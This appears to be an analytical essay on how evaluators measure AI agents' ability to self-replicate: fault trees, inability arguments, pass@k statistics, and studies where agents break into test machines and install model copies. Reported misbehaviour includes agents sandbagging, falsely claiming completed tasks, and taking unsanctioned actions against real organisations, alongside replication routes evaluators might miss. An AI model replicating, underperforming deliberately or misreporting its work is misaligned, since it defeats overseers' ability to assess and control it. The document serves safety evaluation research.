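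Pass@10 is a lenient measure. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds at a task only 6.7% of the time reaches 50%. This leniency is appropriate for showing that an agent can't do a task, since the agent should get every chance to succeed. But a score below 50% doesn't show inability, because even a pass@10 of 40% corresponds to success in about one attempt in twenty. Ten failures in ten attempts still leave some doubt, as an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about 35% of the time.

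The models' clearest failure was on identity checks, which AISI concluded would keep them out of the traditional financial system. This is weaker evidence against replication than it seems, because the same models were good at handling cryptocurrency, the other way to pay in the small tree above. Their trouble with setting up and maintaining copies matters more because every route requires those abilities, but they didn't fail completely at those tasks.

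AISI writes that, under its model of replication, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", and it offers this as evidence for inability arguments. It does not claim that an agent that succeeds at every component could replicate from start to finish. The claim about failure needs a qualification when some tasks are alternatives to each other, because a model that fails one may still have another route. Evaluators therefore have to check where in the task tree the failure occurred.

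AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 families. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were still better at the early stages (obtaining money and machines) than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged them unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

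An average like this tracks progress well, but it cannot show whether a model is unable to replicate. A model could exceed 60% by always succeeding on seven families and never on the other four. It would be unable to replicate if one of those four tested something that every route requires, but it might be able to if all four tested alternatives to things it could already do.

### Routes missing from the tree

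NASA warns that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. A tree of an agent's abilities has the same limit, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* finds no agreed procedure for ensuring that such a list is complete. A missing route especially weakens an argument that an agent is incapable of a task, because the agent may be able to take that route without an ability that seemed necessary.

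In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examined whether small AI models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Copies spreading this way might take days to double in number, but they would need no cloud account or money, and no one could switch them all off from a central point. The small tree above has a branch for breaking into machines, but evaluators who tested that branch only on data-centre servers would miss this route.

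Goemans and colleagues suggest finding the easiest ways to cause harm and testing whether a system can carry them out. If it cannot, they argue, harder ways are unlikely to be a concern. Evaluators then have fewer routes to examine, but they still have to recognise which are easiest. What is easy for an agent may not be easy for a person. A person can pass an identity check with a passport and a webcam, but most people would take far longer to get software running on an unfamiliar TV box.

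Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to deal with attacks that nobody has foreseen, with plans to revise the safety case and to take the system offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could occur faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The shutdown plan also fails if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall other people's copies.

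Evaluators can also test skills that an agent would need on any route, including routes the evaluators haven't thought of. The basic tasks in the 2023 proposal tested such skills. An agent that cannot repair a small bug in its own tools will have difficulty on TV boxes as well as on rented servers. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it works only while agents fail basic tasks. Once agents pass those, evaluators have to rely on harder, more specialised tests, and an agent is more likely to be able to take a route that doesn't require the skills tested.

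### People who help

The inability argument applies only to an agent that acts alone. AISI said that the models' failure on identity checks would be a barrier "without human enablers", and Black and colleagues concluded that replication could soon become possible if models improved in their weak areas or had human assistance. In a fault tree, a willing helper adds an OR branch under nearly every ability, because the helper could open the bank account, lend the agent a server or restart it after a crash. The helper need not know what the help is for, since an agent with money could hire a freelancer online.

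If the argument was only ever about autonomous replication, as a defender could fairly reply, then a developer who wants to show that releasing a model is safe needs another argument to cover agents with helpers. In *Safety Cases*, the red team therefore considers what users could do as well as what the AI system could do. This changes what needs to be tested. Goemans and colleagues ask whether the AI system can raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. One way to find out is an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with the system's help, but such experiments are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real criminals.

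Some steps take a human helper much less work than others. A helper can open a bank account for an agent in an afternoon, but keeping a hidden copy running for months takes sustained work. So if an agent fails only at the identity check, that should not reassure its developer much. If it fails only at maintaining copies, that is reassuring unless someone is prepared to put in a lot of work to help it.

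### Failing a test that the agent could have passed

The second premise holds only if an agent with an ability would pass the test for it. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have completed a task when they had done nothing. Others refused to continue after identifying their environment as simulated, skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to. All of these count as failures in the score, but none shows that the model was unable to do the task.

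Evaluators can catch many of the failures that don't show inability by reading the record of what the agent did. On the identity check, models often tried to draw an ID card from scratch with a basic image-editing program and produced crude results. These failed attempts support a claim of inability, but image generators were improving quickly, and AISI expected later models to do much better on this test. If the record shows that an agent never attempted a step, the evaluators should treat the result as missing and try again with better instructions or further training.

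Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is harder to deal with because it may look like an honest failure in the test record. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests three replies to this concern: the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitoring would have revealed it, or the developer has taken steps to prevent it. The first is itself an inability argument. The paper notes that developers cannot use it when the test measures an ability needed for sandbagging, because they would be assuming what they set out to show.

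For its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no case in which a model's written reasoning mentioned an intention to underperform, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. However, AISI also found that models could sandbag subtly when instructed to, and that its detection methods became less accurate on a complex task with tools, where honest mistakes are more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, so the earlier result is not a reason for reassurance about current models.

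To prevent sandbagging, developers can train the model on examples of good performance at tasks very similar to the test. A model that does well on the training examples would then find it hard to feign inability on new tasks of the same kind. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* identifies several ways this could go wrong. The examples might come from a source less capable than the model, such as a model that was already sandbagging. On a task with many steps, the agent's own actions take it into situations unlike the examples, and it might recognise the difference. The training could also teach a method that doesn't suit the model. For instance, a model might solve physics problems best by writing a simulation, but examples that all use exact derivations would make it less likely to try one.

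The paper also recommends testing models at regular intervals as they become more capable. If a larger model suddenly does worse than its predecessors, the developer should investigate before accepting the score. None of these methods is conclusive, so an inability argument is most convincing for models too weak to sandbag well.

### Simulated banks and cloud providers

AISI used simulated versions of payment processors, cloud providers and other outside services where it could. If a simulated cloud provider is easier to deal with than a real one, an agent that cannot get past it would presumably fail in reality too, but an agent that succeeds may have avoided the hardest part. AISI makes this second point about its own scores, which come from simplified versions of real actions.

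Simulations can also make a task harder than it really is. An agent that one real provider turns away can try dozens of others, but a test might contain only one. A simulation includes only the routes its designers thought of, so it won't reveal any that are missing from their tree. And a model that detects it is in a simulation may stop trying.

Tests on the live internet would avoid these problems, but they endanger other people. In 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents connected to the open internet, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring test runs live (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

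In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. They reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated none of them highly on how far its findings would carry over to real use. They count RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability to replicate autonomously, and another study as weak evidence for it.

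Their rating seems reasonable for RepliBench as a whole, but individual failures vary in strength as evidence. A failure is fairly strong evidence about an agent if the task is easier than its real-life equivalent, tests an ability that every route requires, and has a record showing that the agent tried. It is hardly evidence at all if the task tests one of several alternatives or the agent refused to continue.

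### When an agent passes every component

An agent that passes every component test might still be unable to replicate, because it would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing and carry the results of each into the next. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole process in their tests, although Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps.

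If an agent passes every component test, though, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to replicate because it lacks one of the necessary abilities. The developer could instead show that its permissions, monitoring and reviewers would stop the agent even if it tried to replicate, or offer evidence that the agent would not try. It could also test the agent on the whole task. Failure there would support an inability argument, but it may not do so for long. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models in one series of whole-task replication tests rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months.

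Some developers of safety cases are already preparing to stop relying on claims that a model is unable to do something. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with three separate arguments that together are meant to show that the probability of harm is below 1 in 40,000. One is an inability argument that the model does not combine the stealth of the most skilled humans with basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about language models and how people deploy them. According to the paper, any future version of the safety case is expected to leave this argument out.

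## From component scores to success at the whole task

Suppose the coding agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at each of the four component tests from the previous section: obtaining the weights, obtaining a machine, installing itself and keeping the copy running. These scores alone do not show how often it would do all four in one run. The rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how often its failures fall in the same runs.

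### Multiplying the parts

If A, B, C and D stand for success at the four parts, the chance of completing them all is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Each factor after the first is the chance that the agent succeeds at a part, given that it has succeeded at the earlier parts. If success at each part is independent of the others, these conditional chances equal the separate scores, and the agent completes the whole task 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%.

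Evaluators who don't know how the parts depend on each other can still set limits on how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task needs four parts to succeed, and each does so in 90% of runs. The whole task then succeeds at most 90% of the time, if all the failures fall in the same runs, and at least 60% of the time, if no run contains two failures. In general, the upper limit is the success rate of the weakest part. The lower limit for n parts is the sum of their success rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The limits are narrow when the parts are very reliable (96% to 99% if each of the four succeeds 99% of the time), but they soon become too wide to be useful as reliability falls. If each part succeeds 75% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 0% to 75% of the time, compared with 32% if the parts were independent.

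Dependence between parts can raise or lower the chance of a clean run. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may do badly at several parts in the same run, so failures cluster and the chance of a clean run rises above 66%. An agent with a fixed budget might rent an expensive machine, install itself easily and then run out of money, so success at one part makes failure at another more likely.

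The limits also assume that the separate tests measured each part as it occurs in the chain. A component test usually starts from a state that the evaluators prepared, but in the chain the agent starts from whatever its earlier work left behind. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that robot skills that worked from prepared states became unreliable when the previous skill had left objects displaced or the gripper in an awkward position. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found something similar in data analysis. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the statistical comparison on its own, but no agent passed that stage when it depended on the agent's own results from all the earlier stages.

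Multiplying component scores can also underestimate success at the whole task. In the robotics benchmark *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robot-control model called KinRT completed one combined task in 8% of attempts, although the product of its scores on the two parts was 0.1%. GPT-6 Astra completed the same task in 60% of attempts but completed one of the parts, tested separately, in only 43%. An agent cannot complete a task more often than it completes a step the task requires, so either the gap was due to chance (Astra had only 30 attempts at the combined task) or the separate test was harder than the corresponding step in the combined task.

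An average over the parts is even less informative. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) discusses a benchmark of research projects that typically have eight steps, from obtaining data to writing the report. Agents completed up to about 70% of steps on average, yet the two best finished 3% of whole projects and the others finished none. If each of eight steps independently had a 70% chance of success, about 6% of projects (0.7⁸) would be finished. But the average would also be 70% if seven steps succeeded 80% of the time and one always failed, and then no project would be finished.

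### What a failure costs

*RepliBench* used a pass@10 of 50% as the threshold for its component tests, which corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt if attempts are independent. An agent that must complete four such components in one unbroken run will succeed 0.067⁴ of the time, or about once in 50,000 runs. If it can try each component ten times and keep its progress, it will succeed 0.5⁴ of the time, or once in 16.

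In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine the range between these cases, based on how much progress a failed attempt erases. They prove that if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing k parts within B attempts is at most (B − k + 1) times its chance in one unbroken run. The second row of this table applies their formula to the same four parts.

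| What a failure costs | Attempts allowed | Chance of completing all four parts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole operation | One unbroken run | About 1 in 50,000 |
| All progress so far | 40 in total | At most about 1 in 1,300 |
| One attempt | 10 at each part | 1 in 16 |
| One attempt | 40 in total, on any part | About 1 in 4 |

The last row is better for the agent than the third because attempts left over from one part can go to another.

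A real agent is in the first row if a failed attempt to copy the weights triggers an alert and the reviewer shuts the agent down, because it can't try again. An irreversible mistake, such as sending its only money to the wrong address, has the same effect. The second row resembles what happens when a company wipes the agent's workspace after every failure. The last two rows resemble work with checkpoints, which are saved states the agent can return to. For example, after a failed installation, the agent still has the money in its wallet and a saved copy of the weights. A real operation will probably mix these conditions, since a cloud provider may allow many failed logins while the company's own security team allows no suspicious transfers.

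The rules also determine how quickly the danger grows. While success remains rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of success if a failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress through four parts.

These figures all assume that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. An agent that doesn't know a provider's current commands may fail ten times for the same reason. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's test records in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task were either all successes or all failures. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

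Multiplying component scores can be badly misleading when the components share a hidden common cause, even if the tests are accurate. Suppose a company's firewall is misconfigured on 5% of days, and the agent can easily do both parts of its task on those days but neither on other days. Tests on separate days would give each part a score of 5%, and multiplying would give 0.25%, but the true chance of completing the task on any one day is 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example of this form to show that their limits require the chance of success to stay low whatever has already happened in the operation, not just on average.

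### Milestones and expert bits

Evaluators could avoid these calculations by running the whole task many times, but that is expensive when success is rare. If a task has two parts and the agent succeeds at each 5% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 400 runs, and 100 runs will probably include no successes. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this problem.

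The first was the milestone method, in which evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*). In the example above, a hundred attempts at each part would yield about five successes per part, enough for a rough estimate.

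Where an agent failed every attempt, multiplying the observed success rates would give zero, so Phuong's group instead calculated an upper limit on the chance of success. On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. The group put the chance of success in one complete trial below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues later reanalysed these forty failures to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of success might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

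Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks, using GPT-4o for most of them and making a hundred attempts at each milestone and at each whole task. The estimates were good when they counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the estimates were too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval. The method allows for only one sequence of steps, but agents can reach the answer through others. If the task is a dangerous act, only the outcome matters, so the method underestimates the risk.

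The second method measured how much help an agent needed. At each step the model proposed several continuations, and the evaluators ranked them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert then chose the highest-ranked one that looked useful. Choosing the continuation at rank i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) "bits" of help, which is 1 bit for the first and about 3.6 for the third. The evaluators converted the bits into an estimated chance of success by multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) across the steps. If the expert chose the first continuation twice and then the third, the estimate was 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

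Accepting the agent's first suggestion still counts as one bit of help, which halves the estimated chance of success. An agent whose first suggestion was right at ten steps in a row would have an estimated chance of 1 in 1,024, although it had needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little relation to actual success rates and were always too low.

Several other approaches now serve the same purpose as these two. RepliBench reports results for each part without multiplying them. Agents complete some whole replication tasks often enough for evaluators to count successes directly and use milestones to record how far the failed runs got. METR's time horizon compares agents by the length of task they can complete, so evaluators don't have to list the parts. For tasks that agents still always fail, Højmark and colleagues recommended sampling techniques designed for rare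 events, and the limits in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* at least make explicit the assumed consequences of a failure.

### A half-life for agents

Many long tasks have no obvious division into parts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed modelling an agent's failures like radioactive decay, with a constant hazard. However long the agent has already lasted, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by the time a human would take. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

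With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, set 0.5^(t/h) = 0.8 and take logarithms:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He suggested that tasks contain many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

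The constant-hazard model did not fit human performance. Humans completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so the model would predict a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was more than 20%.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the chance of success is 0.5^((t/h)^k). This is Ord's model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for humans. The result persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, this greatly changes the predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than an hour.

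| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% |
| Success at 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

Hamilton found that this curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their predictions at very high success rates differ enormously. A developer therefore cannot rely on either to estimate how long an agent can work with 99% reliability.

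Ord had also noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and fifteen minutes on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Of the one-hour tasks, it completes 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. Of the two-hour tasks, it completes 71% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 36% overall. If a single constant hazard applied to all the tasks, the two-hour rate would be 0.45², or 20%. The agent seems less likely to fail as it goes on because nearly all its two-hour successes are on easy tasks.

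Zhao shows that curves like Hamilton's cannot distinguish this mixture from a hazard that falls within each task, and proposes running each task twice. If the hazard within tasks is constant, two runs of a one-hour task will both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task (36% in the example). The hazard rises within tasks if double successes are more common than that, and falls if they are rarer. Applying the test to METR's records, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data sets, the results suggested a rising one. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The test also assumes that repeated runs do not share a cause of failure, and even a real effect might only mean that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for agents. Ord's change of mind was therefore premature,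 though his original model has not been confirmed either.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied long tasks more directly, by controlling every step. They began with the same arithmetic: if a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing H steps falls to s when H = ln s / ln p. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps, so an improvement that barely shows in a test of single steps makes the feasible task ten times longer.

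Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models did much better when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

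Accuracy at individual turns fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. Very large models were almost perfect when the record was entirely correct, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so they tend to add another wrong sum to a text full of them.

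Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models answering directly could add no more than six. These models are now more than a year old, and the task gave them no chance to correct mistakes. The results are still good evidence that a model can score well on a single step but poorly on a task with many steps.

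Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several components inside the same 400-step run. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to keep a ledger, recognise repeated entries and number each line. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while the rest of the work on each line suffered far less, if at all. In another test, Serval added ten to one of the model's line numbers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the correct number before each step fixed the numbering within two steps. A separate counting test would have given this model a perfect score and missed the weakness.

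### Recovery and planning

Ord's explanation and the simplest formula in Sinha and colleagues' paper both assume that errors are final, but in practice an agent can often notice and repair them. If an agent goes wrong at 5% of steps and never recovers, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it repairs half of its errors without using extra steps, its effective failure rate falls to 2.5% per step and it succeeds 60% of the time. Testing each step separately would give the same scores in both cases if each test ended at the first mistake.

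In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one recording, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed, reopened the airline's site and resumed the search. Agents repaired 55% of errors in the desktop recordings but only 33% in a set of web recordings made with GPT-5. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that only about 19% of faulty steps were later corrected.

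Software around the model can help too. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents return to a saved state with a record of what had gone wrong, and success on long tasks improved. This makes an unbroken run more like the lower rows of the earlier table, but only where the scaffold controls the environment, so it cannot reverse a payment or silence an alarm.

Planning is harder to isolate because evaluators who set four component tests have already decided what the four parts are and their order, which may be the hardest part of the task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents which satisfy most of the individual constraints on a plan often fail to satisfy all of them. This doesn't necessarily mean they lack an ability, since an agent that meets each of ten constraints 90% of the time, independently, would meet all ten only 35%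 of the time. The neuroscience case study attributes part of its agents' failure to the lack of a step-by-step breakdown in the shortest version of the instructions. But no agent passed the final stage with detailed instructions either, so that result cannot distinguish poor planning from poor execution.

A cleaner comparison would test the coding agent on the replication task both with the four parts listed and with only the goal stated. If it succeeded much more often with the list, planning would be the obstacle, and anyone could remove that obstacle by supplying the list. Planning can also make an agent more capable than its component scores imply. For example, an agent that is bad at installing software might look for a machine that already has it installed.

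## Tests of the whole task in self-replication and network intrusion

By early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both tested their models on subtasks related to self-replication and concluded that the risk was small. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai instead gave agents the whole task. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that a subtask such as installing an open-source model is less dangerous, because the installed model cannot make further copies, whereas a copy of the whole agent can. That is true of a bare model, but their own results showed that an open-source model installed with a scaffold can make further copies. A clear advantage of a whole-task test is that the agent must work out the steps for itself, and the Fudan group's instructions gave the goal without any procedure.

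### Copying onto a machine that the agent can already use

Pan and colleagues counted a run as self-replication if the agent made a running copy of itself, with the same functions, that would keep working after the original was switched off. This ruled out most closed models. An agent built on an OpenAI model, for example, depends on OpenAI's servers, so every copy would stop if the company turned them off. The group therefore used 32 models with downloadable weights, from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, each in the same general-purpose scaffold.

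In each of its ten attempts, an agent had to log in to the target machine, transfer its files, and start the model and the scaffold there. The machine had only basic software, so the agent also had to find out what was missing and install it. An attempt succeeded if both the model and the scaffold were running on the target and answered queries.

Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. Pan and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, but one success shows that an agent can do the task. In most cases the agents explored the machine to learn how they were set up, then wrote a plan and revised it when something broke. Some stopped other programs in their way. In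 further trials, some agents also copied themselves onto machines with missing software, restricted network access or too little disk space.

These results seem to contradict the companies' tests. The successful models ranked well below OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards, yet the companies found that their stronger models could do only a few of the key subtasks. Either the companies had not brought out their models' full ability, or their subtasks required something the Fudan task did not.

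Pan and colleagues favour the first explanation. They criticise the companies for publishing too little about their scaffolds, and their own scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead. But the second explanation must be at least partly right, because the Fudan researchers had given the agents access to the target machine. The agents did not have to earn money, rent a server, pass an identity check or break in anywhere. For the coding agent, this would be like testing installation and weight transfer on a machine somebody else had supplied.

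### Breaking in before copying

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, also required agents to break into the machine that would host the copy. The test used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent and a set of model weights. The other ran a web application with one deliberate weakness, which the agent had to find and use to gain full control of the machine. It then had to transfer the weights, start the model and check that the new copy responded. The agent received no human help beyond a single prompt, which listed the main stages in order.

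The researchers tested several sizes of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With Qwen, one agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of working memory. The closed models did everything in one session. They had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B.

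The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding those in which the agent refused the task. The number after a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs | Full control of target | Model files located | Weights on target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 26% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 23% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 56% | 33% |
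| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 97% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 89% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 94% | 81% | 33% |

A test of intrusion alone would have missed nearly all the progress of the Claude models. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the rate of working copies rose from 6% to 16% and then to 81% across three releases of Opus, while the rate of successful intrusion stayed at or near 100%. GPT-5 would have looked as dangerous as Opus 4.6 on such a test, but it never produced a working copy.

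Separate tests of the later stages could have found some of these weaknesses, and RepliBench does test the installation of copies. However, the main point of failure changed from one release to the next. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 86% of runs and started the copied model in 70%, but the copied model answered in only 16%. Component tests chosen to match the failures of Opus 4 would have shown a large improvement in Opus 4.5, although its rate of working copies rose by only ten percentage points.

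### The better intruder made fewer copies

Qwen3.6-35B gained control of the target more often than Qwen3.6-27B (81% of runs against 58%) but produced a working copy less often (13% against 33%). Ranking the two models by intrusion would therefore give the wrong order for replication.

The order reversed at the handoff between the two agents. After gaining control, Qwen3.6-27B started the second agent in 27 of 28 runs, but Qwen3.6-35B did so in only 10 of 25. If Qwen3.6-35B had matched the smaller model at that step and kept its own success rates elsewhere, it would have produced working copies in about 31% of runs, almost as often as the smaller model. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the differences in intrusion and working copies, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference at the handoff.

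Qwen3.5-122B also lost most of its runs there. It gained control of the target 30 times but started the second agent only 15 times, and that agent located the model files 12 times. Starting a second agent takes a single command, which the prompt supplied almost in full, so a list of dangerous abilities would probably not include it.

The handoff exists only because Air and colleagues chose to divide the work, and another scaffold might remove the problem. They attribute most failures after the handoff to full working memory or transfers that ran out of time, not to limits on capability. The results therefore rank particular agents, each with its scaffold, and a better scaffold could change the order. But this also limits what a component test of the model can establish, because the most important obstacle was not in any of the model's separate skills.

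Agents also skipped steps that the researchers had expected. On a second target, 107 of 114 runs gained full control, but only 90 of them logged in with a stolen password, which was supposed to come first. The weakness in that target let an agent run commands without logging in. Dividing 107 by 90 gives a 119% success rate for the step from login to full control, which shows that login was not necessary.

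In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, instead of copying the weights from its own machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. A component test that required copying the weights would have counted these runs as failures. That test would still be relevant for an agent whose developer keeps the weights secret, because the agent could not download them from a public site.

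### Copies that make more copies

Pan and colleagues had worried that a copy might copy itself, and Air and colleagues tested this. They saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then had the copies attack new targets with different weaknesses. The first copies produced working copies of their own in 9% of runs, and the next generation did so in 6%, again excluding refusals.

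In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It received one prompt at the start and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had arranged the network so that each copy would find its next target at the same address. They stopped the chain after the third copy, which was working and could have continued. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed. The same model produced a working copy in a third of its attempts on the first target. At that rate, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 attempts.

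### What the replication tests left out

The targets in the Palisade study were easy. Each had a single weakness, no firewall and no intrusion detection, and each stored a password in a place where real web applications rarely keep one. The agents also knew each target's address, and each target had the expensive chips and disk space needed to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle in reality, but they did not test this.

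The agents did not have to pay for anything, and a run counted as a success once the copy answered. The tests therefore did not measure the ability to keep a copy running, which was among the weakest abilities in AISI's component tests. A security team that noticed the intrusion a day later could have removed every copy.

The rates also exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in 33% of the runs it attempted but only 15% of all runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring capability, especially because the Qwen models often accepted the same task when the researchers described it as a competition or a safety test. But the 33% is not a good estimate of how often GPT-5.4 would replicate a model if asked.

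The term "replication" fits the closed models' results only loosely. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, the new machine was running Qwen, so Claude had not replicated by Pan and colleagues' definition. The 81% measures how well Claude can break into an easy target and install a large model there. To copy itself, Claude would first have to obtain its own weights, which Anthropic protects, and then find hardware able to run a much more demanding model.

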